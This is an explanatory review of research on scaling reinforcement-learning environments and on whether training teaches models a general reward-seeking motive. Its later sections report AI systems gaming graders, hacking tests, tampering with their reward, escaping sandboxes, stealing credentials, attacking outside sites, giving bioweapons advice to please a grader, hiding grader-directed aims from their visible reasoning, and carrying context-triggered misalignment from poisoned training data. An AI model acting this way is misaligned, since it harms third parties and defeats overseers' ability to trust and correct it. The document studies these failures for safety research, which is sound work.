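Building 400 environments by hand takes a lot of expert work. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them instead. They gave it about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and asked for eight environments per keyword, each with code to generate problems and check answers. The same model reviewed the environments and revised the faulty ones. The researchers then removed environments where the problems meant to be harder weren't, which left 418.

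They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 problems from these environments:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied reasoning tasks) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (harder replacements for them) | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.8 | 14.0 |

The maths gains are the best evidence of carry-over here, because the researchers supplied no problems from maths datasets. The BIG-Bench Hard result is harder to interpret because the researchers got some of their keywords by showing a model one problem from each of the benchmark's tasks. A keyword of one or two words can't leak an answer, but it can steer the environments towards the topics on the test.

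Part of the gain may also be easy to get without training. With three worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model scored 70.4 on BIG-Bench Hard and the trained model scored 73.2, so the gap shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the trained model scored only slightly above the 13.1 that comes from always giving each task's most common answer.

He and colleagues also compare their model with one trained on SynLogic, a collection of 35 hand-made tasks. The SynLogic model scored 66.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, 8.7 points below theirs. But that score comes from SynLogic's own paper, and He and colleagues found that the paper's method of extracting answers understated scores. Correcting the method raised the untrained model's score, with three examples, from 62.7 to 70.4, so the real gap between the two trained models is probably smaller than 8.7 points.

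### Whether the gains level off

He and colleagues also varied the number of environments while keeping the total at about 16,000 problems. The model scored 71.2 on BIG-Bench Hard with 25 environments, 69.9 with 100, and 75.2 with 400. They conclude that a large collection is crucial, but the dip at 100 suggests that the choice of environments, or chance differences between runs, can matter as much as quadrupling the number of environments. The three scores show no sign of a ceiling at 400.

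Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, report diminishing returns from adding training environments. They had AI agents build 85 simulated collections of tools for work such as shopping, travel and finance, and trained Qwen3 models on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. They repeated the training with random subsets of 50 and 75 environments. They tested the models on conversations from BFCL-v3, a benchmark of calling tools correctly, so the test environments were new but of a familiar kind. Scores rose with each increase, but less from 75 to 85 environments than from 50 to 75. Xu and colleagues suggest that the later environments overlapped more with earlier ones.

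However, the first increase added 25 environments and the second added ten. If each environment contributed equally, the second gain would be 40% of the first, so a smaller second gain does not by itself show that returns are falling.

The sets in *RLVE* have the opposite problem. Each is several times the size of the last, so accuracy can rise at each step even while each extra environment adds much less. Suppose every fourfold increase added the same number of points. Going from 1 environment to 4 would take 3 new ones, but the same gain would take 768 new ones when going from 256 to 1,024. Developers who pay for each environment would see this as levelling off, even though accuracy would keep rising.

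The number of environments is also a poor guide when the environments differ in quality. Xu and colleagues compared their system with two others built on the same Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 24.1 over four agent benchmarks before training. The average was 25.5 for a system trained on 526 environments, 29.6 for one trained on 191, and 30.8 for their own, trained on 85. At 8 billion parameters, the system trained on 526 environments scored slightly below the original Qwen3 model. The three systems used different tasks and training methods, so this isn't a clean test of quantity, but it does show that training on 85 environments can lead to higher scores than training on 526.

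An average can also hide a failure to carry over. One of the four benchmarks simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. After training by Xu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model's airline score rose from 32.0 to 44.0 and its shop score from 43.0 to 43.9, but its telecoms score fell from 21.9 to 13.2. The two smaller models' telecoms scores also fell. The seven training domains included commerce and travel but not telecoms. The supervised stage of training caused the losses, and the reinforcement learning that followed recovered about a tenth of the loss in the 8-billion-parameter model, half in the smallest model and about 90% in the 4-billion-parameter one.

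Some evidence suggests that variety matters even with very few environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares two versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained to program. One trained on 25,000 real contest problems. The other trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments, one of which was fuzzing, the search for inputs that make a program fail. The version trained on four environments did better on maths tests, a new kind of task for both versions, and was more likely to solve a coding problem at least once in ten tries. Artificial problems may differ from real ones in ways besides variety, so these gains can't be attributed to the number of environments alone.

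### Mechanize and the bet on numbers

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, learned from enough general text to handle many tasks after seeing a few examples, often better than models adjusted for each task. In June, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of the environment company Mechanize predicted a similar change in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They agreed that existing reinforcement learning methods carried over badly to new tasks, but expected training across thousands of diverse environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new ones.

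They estimated that this would take tasks worth roughly 10,000 years of human work. They started from 600,000 maths problems for DeepSeek-R1, which at five minutes each come to about six years, and multiplied by a thousandfold increase in computing. DeepSeek's own count was 88,000 checkable questions, for which the same calculation gives about 840 years. Fixing a bug takes longer than five minutes, so the true figure is probably higher, but the estimate depends heavily on the starting figures.

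To get so many tasks, Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training", in which a model must use a detailed specification to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. Existing software is plentiful, and comparing two programs' behaviour is more objective than judging an essay. They doubted that this would be enough to automate all work, since a model could become an excellent programmer without learning to manage people or plan outside software.

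The 2026 experiments support the direction of their prediction more than its size. Adding environments has usually improved performance on new ones of a familiar kind, but the controlled tests stop at a few hundred environments and 8 billion parameters. Neither the 3.37-point gain in *RLVE* nor the average gain of 3.4 points on unseen environments in Xi and colleagues' work looks like a GPT-3 moment. Mechanize would say these experiments are too small, which is fair, but it sells environments and so benefits if laboratories believe they need thousands more.

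Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, a post from February 2026, provides some support from a much larger model. It credits most of the post-training improvement over the previous generation to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". The evidence is the model's average rank on five benchmarks of tool use and planning. A rank shows which models it overtook but not by how much, and tool use was not a new kind of task for the model, which had trained in many tool environments.

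### Karpathy on uneven ability

Karpathy argues that animals become generally competent because many different failures can kill them. The average reward J is a sum over environments, while an animal's chance of surviving several dangers is closer to a product. Suppose one policy passes two tasks 90% and 10% of the time, and another passes each 50% of the time. Their averages are equal, but an animal that needed to pass both tasks would survive 9% of the time with the first policy's pass rates and 25% with the second's.

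Maximising the product of the pass rates, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms, could make performance more even across the environments in the mixture. But no formula for combining pass rates can reward competence in an environment outside the mixture, and the telecoms scores suggest that weaknesses in such environments can grow unnoticed.

The Qwen3.5 results also look uneven. Compared with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, an earlier and larger model from the same company, Qwen3.5 doubled its score on the agent benchmark Tool Decathlon, from 18.8 to 38.3, and rose from 33.5 to 46.1 on MCP-Mark, another test of tool use. Its score fell from 93.3 to 91.3 on the 2026 AIME exam and from 83.9 to 80.9 on a set of olympiad maths problems. The models differ in size and design, so the environments may not explain all of these changes, but the improvement is largest where Alibaba Cloud says it expanded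 training, much as Karpathy would expect.

His account explains carry-over between different kinds of task less well. Models got better at school maths after training on logic puzzles, and better at shopping tasks after training on quiz questions. A purely uneven collection of skills would not produce these gains.

### Sutskever on copying benchmarks

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, offered a different explanation in a November 2025 interview. He argued that developers build environments that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on, which helps explain why models seem more capable on benchmarks than in ordinary use. On this view, the problem is partly due to developers' choices rather than reinforcement learning itself.

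Some developers train on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, as NVIDIA did when it selected office tasks similar to those in GDPval. Surge AI, a data company that supplies environments, trained models with supervised examples and reinforcement learning in office environments named after the benchmark Toolathlon. Their scores then rose by 17.3 points on held-out tasks of the trained kind, 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench and 3.5 on the tool-calling benchmark BFCL-V4. A point may be harder to gain on some of these tests than on others, but the gains shrink roughly as the tests get less like the training. Because Surge AI has a commercial reason to publish good results, the small gains on the more distant benchmarks are more believable than the large gain on its own tasks.

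Other results suggest that copying benchmarks is only part of the problem. He and colleagues took keywords from BIG-Bench Hard but not from GSM8K, and their model gained about nine points on each. Training on the puzzles in *RLVE* improved scores on benchmarks that the puzzles did not imitate. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training in one environment did little for performance in most of the others. The narrow training mixture is enough to explain that result, regardless of which benchmarks were chosen.

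### Games learned during play

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes closer than the others to testing a new kind of environment. It consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must work out while playing. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March. The models tested had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that training on enough environments produces quick adaptation to new ones.

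Six months later, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which uses the same surrounding program for every company's model. This result makes it hard to argue that models trained this way can't learn unfamiliar games, but it is much less clear what changed.

A score depends partly on the harness, the program that surrounds the model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it as it plays. The model's weights were the same, so the 37-point gain came from how the harness handled information. A player that has to discover rules by experiment needs to remember what it has tried, so better use of a long context could also explain part of the improvement since March.

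Outsiders also don't know how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, or which environments OpenAI used. The models that scored 0.5% and 62.7% came from different companies and probably differed in size, initial training on text, and computing used per game. An experiment like *RLVE*'s, which trains the same starting model on different numbers of environments, would isolate the effect of adding environments, but nobody outside OpenAI can run it on GPT-6 Astra.

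The most important unknown is whether the training included similar games. The foundation keeps its test games semi-private, which makes them harder to memorise, but a developer or supplier could build hundreds of others in which a player must discover the rules. For a model trained on those, the ARC-AGI-3 games would be new environments of a familiar kind. The rise to 62.7% would then be impressive evidence for the sort of carry-over already seen with puzzles, and also a good example of what Sutskever was complaining about. If OpenAI did not train on similar games, the score would be the best evidence so far for Mechanize's prediction.

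## Does the mixture teach one motive or many local habits?

A model can carry motives and habits, as well as skills, into a new environment. If it was rewarded for passing tests in bug-fixing tasks, it may have learned to aim for a working program, to follow a routine of editing and rerunning, or to work out what the tests check and satisfy that. Its training scores don't show which it learned, because each can produce the same patch.

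Calling one of these a *motive* means that the model's choices depend on a particular thing and would change if that thing changed. It need not imply that the model has feelings.

### One unfamiliar task

Suppose a policy trained on maths, debugging and office work has to write a safety notice for a swimming pool, a task unlike any in its training mixture. The task folder contains a script that passes any notice that has at least 100 words and mentions a lifeguard.

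If the policy is a collection of local habits, its behaviour depends on which training environments the folder resembles. The script might trigger the habit of running the tests after every edit, and the word "safety" might trigger the style of a rubric-graded chat task. The notice could turn out well or badly, and nobody could predict which without knowing the training tasks.

If the policy has one motive that earns reward in every environment, such as reward-seeking, it reads the script and writes whatever passes. Leaving out the depth of the water doesn't matter. The prediction is the same for a legal brief or a spreadsheet, as long as the policy can work out what will score well.

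A policy could also combine the two. It might write to satisfy the script when the folder looks like a coding environment, but write an ordinary, useful notice when a pool manager asks for one in a chat window.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that scores well without representing the grader is not reward-seeking by this definition. The paper treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, so the same model can seek reward in agentic tasks and not in chat. The definition therefore allows for the combined case.

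### Why variety might favour one motive

Suppose one of sixteen attempts at the date bug begins by guessing which dates the hidden tests cover, and it passes. GRPO reinforces the whole attempt, including the guessing. In a maths environment, it also reinforces a correct attempt that begins by considering which answer format the checker accepts. Only environments with tests reinforce the habit of rerunning them. A policy that relies on separate tricks has to learn one for each environment, but it has to learn how to look for what earns reward only once.

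*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this intuition into a small model. It sorts attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't. If a fraction p of attempts reason about reward and earn a on average, and the others earn b, the average reward in an environment is

$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The post calls b the local skill. Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid function of its log-odds, which training can adjust. When training follows the gradient of R and all three are equally easy to learn, the log-odds of reasoning about reward grow at the rate p(1 − p)(a − b), and the log-odds of the local skill grow at the rate (1 − p)b(1 − b).

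Suppose that at first 1% of attempts reason about reward, and that these pass 60% of the time while the others pass 30%. Reasoning about reward then grows at a speed of about 0.003 and the local skill at about 0.21, which is 70 times as fast. In a single environment, the model soon gets good at the task without thinking about reward, so the advantage of thinking about it shrinks.

Adding environments favors the tendency to reason about reward if that tendency transfers completely and local skills don't transfer at all. Every environment then strengthens the same tendency, while each local skill grows only through training in its own environment. If 1% of attempts reason about reward at the start, the tendency and each local skill begin growing equally fast with 70 environments. If only 0.1% do, it takes 700. If 1% do but the tendency transfers only half as well, it takes about 139.

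These figures cover only the start of training. The post also runs the equations to the end of training and defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. It rises as the initial share of reward-seeking attempts falls. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments, some more alike than others, gave the same pattern, provided that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do.

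The result depends mostly on those two conditions, though. The model also assumes that every attempt is either wholly reward-seeking or not at all, that transfer adds up linearly, and that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeking attempt. One commenter pointed out that if reward-seeking depends on local skill in each environment, training shouldn't favour it. For example, thinking about the tests doesn't fix the date library unless the AI also knows how leap years work.

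Another commenter observed that arithmetic generalises well too, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. This limits the argument more seriously, because training on varied environments favours whatever transfers, which could just as well be careful reading of instructions. The models in *RLVE* did better on unseen puzzles after training on more environments, but that result alone doesn't show whether they had learned a common motive or a common skill.

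### Motives that look alike in training

Mallen and Shlegeris published the behavioural selection model in 2025 as a way to predict which patterns of thought would cause themselves to survive training. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives three main answers. A *fitness-seeker* aims at reward, or at something else close to the cause of its selection. A *schemer* has an unrelated long-term goal and does what training rewards because surviving training will give it the power to pursue that goal later. A *kludge* is a bundle of aims that happened to work on the training tasks, such as hardcoding test cases and flattering the user.

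At their best, all three behave identically during training and exploit a faulty grader when they can, so it is risky to infer a motive from reward hacking alone. After training, a capable fitness-seeker has a reason to find new ways of getting a high score whenever a new opportunity comes up. A kludge has no such reason and is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently, so its faults resemble the ones it already had in training.

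Writers on AI safety have often contrasted reward-seekers with schemers, as Ajeya Cotra did with her "sycophants" and "schemers". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that these categories are too narrow, because a model that wanted to be deployed, whatever its score, would be about as plausible and would pose different risks. Mallen's follow-up has a larger reservation. Explaining a model's motives by selection leaves out the effect of its own reflection on what it wants, which Mallen thinks might be the dominant cause. Similarly, much of human motivation comes from culture rather than ancestral selection.

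### The case for habits

The opposing argument starts from a point made by Sotala's commenter, that reward only sets the strength of an update, and the update reinforces whatever computations led to the action. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations that get stronger are about rubbish and bins. If the room was blue, every rewarded action also went with blue walls, yet few people would expect the robot to start seeking blue walls. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training, so a high training score gives no special reason to think that the policy is pursuing reward.

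On this view, reward hacking is weak evidence of reward-seeking. A policy that hardcodes a test's expected outputs has learned a shortcut for that task, but it need not prefer higher reward to completing the task in general.

The argument dates from 2022, and it is weaker for language models. A robot trained from scratch has no concept of reward to reinforce, but a language model trained on text about reinforcement learning does, so an early update can strengthen reasoning that uses the concept. Supporters also grant that in a broad mixture every task could reinforce reasoning about reward, while each habit gets reinforcement only from its own task. This is the mechanism in *Physics of RL*. The remaining dispute is over how much this shared reasoning helps compared with the habits.

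Selective breeding illustrates the same view. Breeders selected dogs for how they behaved around people, not for reproductive success in general. Over about ten thousand years, dogs acquired lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Language-model training resembles this more than wild evolution, because developers choose the environments and the graders. If the comparison is right, a trained model adapts to the situations developers put it in, and we should not expect it to pursue reward in every setting, just as we don't expect a dog to maximise its number of descendants.

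Supporters of the analogy acknowledge that it has gaps. Breeders have to wait for useful mutations, while the gradient shows which way to change the model. No gene represents what an owner wants from a dog, while a language model can describe its developers' wishes in detail. Supporters find this encouraging, because training can attach behaviour to such concepts. But a model that can represent its developers' wishes can also represent its grader, which a dog can't do, so the ability that makes training more precise than breeding also makes reward-seeking possible.

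### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model's behaviour depends on what the grader rewards, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues tested this on checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

Two copies of each checkpoint were trained further on synthetic documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. If the prompt had stated these preferences instead, the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. Both copies then attempted a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

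| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it trained on any documents. The checkpoint's honesty therefore depended mostly on whether it believed honesty earned reward.

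They repeated the procedure with harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers during the run. The gap changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Training a model to reward hack had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 points on average before further training, and by 86 after being trained to cheat on tests.

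This is the best evidence so far that a common motive can develop as a side effect of training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of varied environments, because the late checkpoint had more training than the early one and the experiment did not compare runs with few and many environments. The trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others.

Someone reading only the models' reasoning would have missed some of the behaviour. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy the grader in 39–42%. In one transcript, a model was asked for an odd number, but metadata exposed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues picked that transcript as a striking case, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

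### Reward hacking that spreads

Other researchers train a model to exploit faulty graders in one setting, then look for misbehaviour in others. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025), models learned to cheat in coding environments that Anthropic had used in real training, and then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Safety training on chat-style prompts made the models behave well in chat-like tests, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

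Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They left three loopholes in a programming environment. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In the others, the model had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them.

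The hacking was easy to reproduce. With the loopholes in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, even though they were asked not to. With the documents, the Allen Institute for AI's two Olmo models learned to cheat, but OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did not.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The highest overall score from the documents alone was 12.8%, in one run of the smaller Olmo model. That score averages six tests, and 10.8 of the 12.8 points came from a test about framing a colleague, in which the model misbehaved 65% of the time. The comparison model, which trained in the same environment with the loopholes closed, also drifted a little towards misbehaviour. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the prompts with the documents, the largest gpt-oss model misbehaved significantly less than the original. The documents also raised the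 misbehaviour scores of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning.

So learning to cheat does not automatically make a model generally disposed to misbehave. But these experiments used a single family of coding tasks, and a motive that is useful because it works across varied tasks might need more variety to develop.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, used a much larger mixture. They trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Anthropic's Opus, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable, to imitate a real run whose developers had made little effort to prevent hacking. In simulated security evaluations, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

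In one simulation, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared real and then attacked it. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack in these tests.

Yet Hacker-Opus looked aligned in evaluations with no clear grader, or where no misbehaviour would earn reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted by a commenter on *RL creates split personas*, describes a related experiment with much the same outcome. The model in that experiment also didn't seem aware of its own tendency to hack.

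Separate habits are a poor explanation for a model that applies the same aim to cyberattacks, weapons advice and its own reward function. A single motive explains this well. It can also explain the model's good behaviour elsewhere, because a model that seeks reward has nothing to pursue when it sees no reward available. But its behaviour in those settings must then come from something else, presumably earlier training, and nothing guarantees that this behaviour is stable.

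The simulations copied real incidents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents in the real attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked. Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Anthropic assessed incidents involving its own models and could not identify a single root cause. It also admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

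### Behaviour behind a trigger

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), at Truthful AI and elsewhere, showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can easily learn to misbehave only in certain contexts. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless, then asked it ordinary questions. "How do I make a quick buck?" never produced a misaligned answer, but the same question about the maritime industry did 4.3% of the time. A remark about boredom on a road trip never did either, but a remark about boredom on a fishing trip produced misaligned answers 8.7% of the time.

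Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked it to format them as Python strings. A model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good chat still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code.

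These models gave misaligned answers about boredom and money, though nobody had trained them to. They had learned something broader than poisoning recipes, and whether it appeared depended on a small cue, such as a reference to the sea or a formatting instruction. This fits the combined account better than the idea of hundreds of unconnected tricks. However, the models learned by imitating examples, and reinforcement learning might attach behaviour to cues differently.

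Other triggers look more like habits. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces odd behaviours in frontier and open models to how developers assemble training data from many sources, each with its own purpose. In one case models rejected true statements, apparently because they had learned from part of the data to reject false ones. Removing those examples, or adding some in which the model accepts a true statement, suppressed the error.

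### How both can grow in the same run

*RL creates split personas* (Betley, 2026) explains such triggers with two kinds of update. When an environment rewards cheating, training teaches the model both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in environments like that one. Training in other environments cancels the general lesson, but parts of the specific one remain.

Suppose a policy has one weight that affects cheating everywhere and another for each of two kinds of environment. Each kind supplies half of the prompts, and cheating is rewarded in one and fails in the other. If the two halves produce updates of equal size, the shared weight gets +1 from one half and −1 from the other, so it doesn't change. The two local weights change by +1 and −1, so the policy learns to cheat in one kind of environment and not in the other. To do this, it must recognise which kind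 it is in, as it had to in the earlier case of thorough and brief answers. Biologists would call this ability to change behaviour with the environment plasticity.

By contrast, working out what the grader checks helps the policy find a loophole where there is one and produce an acceptable solution where there isn't, so both halves of the mixture push the shared weight the same way. A single run could therefore teach a general tendency to attend to the grader, along with local rules about when to cheat. Training on a variety of environments would strengthen the tendency and leave the rules specific. This is a hypothesis, since none of the experiments above measured updates this way, but it would account for both Hacker-Opus and the fish recipes.

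Betley instead describes reinforcement learning as teaching the model to adopt whichever *persona*, or set of values and beliefs, earns the most reward in a given context. Suppose training rewards a one-word answer whenever the prompt contains "banana". Betley thinks the model simply gives one-word answers when the word appears, and doubts that it imagines a grader who likes them.

A habit can include beliefs too. According to an Anthropic report that Betley cites, Claude Mythos 5 noted during a security exercise that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the internet it saw was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections, although they were genuine. Betley suggests that no training environment had ever rewarded concluding that the setting was real. The same model might give a sensible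 answer if someone asked whether the setting was real, but still reach the convenient conclusion when a task depended on it.

Betley concedes that this account does not explain why models mention graders more as training goes on. Betley gives about 30% to one suggestion, that "the grader would want this" works as an all-purpose excuse. An originally well-behaved model will rarely say that it intends to do harm, so training has little chance to reinforce that, but it can easily reinforce a justification. A commenter replied that reasoning about graders seems to raise the reward models earn, even when there is nothing to excuse. If so, such reasoning is a useful strategy as well as an excuse.

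### Separating the accounts

*From personas to intentions* argues that most methods for studying models' personas describe behaviour without producing evidence that could distinguish between competing motives. An experiment could provide better evidence by independently varying whether a new task contains cues from the training environments and whether it contains a visible grader that rewards something the user doesn't want.

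| New task | Local habits | One reward-seeking motive | Reward-seeking tied to familiar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cues and a visible grader | Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Misbehaves |
| Training cues, no grader | Misbehaves | Behaves normally | Behaves normally |
| Visible grader, no training cues | Behaves normally | Misbehaves | Behaves normally |
| Neither | Behaves normally | Behaves normally | Behaves normally |

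The models misbehaved on the fish recipes, which belong in the second row. This favours local habits, though broader ones than the name suggests. The second-row evidence is complicated, however, because a reward-seeker that sees familiar surroundings may assume a hidden grader exists. The third row is the most informative. Hacker-Opus's advice on bioweapons may belong there, since the request looks nothing like a coding task, but how much it counts depends on whether any of the 80 environments graded answers of that kind.

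To test the argument about variety, researchers could take one starting model, train copies on nested sets of environments as *RLVE* did, and then use contrasting documents to measure how strongly each copy follows its grader. If the argument is right, copies trained on more environments should follow the grader more strongly when the total amount of training is the same. *Physics of RL* proposes using small models, in which researchers could measure or even set how well reward-seeking transfers and how much it helps. It argues that analyzing existing large runs is hopeless because nobody could check each assumption separately.

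Any such test also has to work on models that can recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. It would have counted as aligned on a simple questionnaire, even though the questionnaire was meant to detect that motive.
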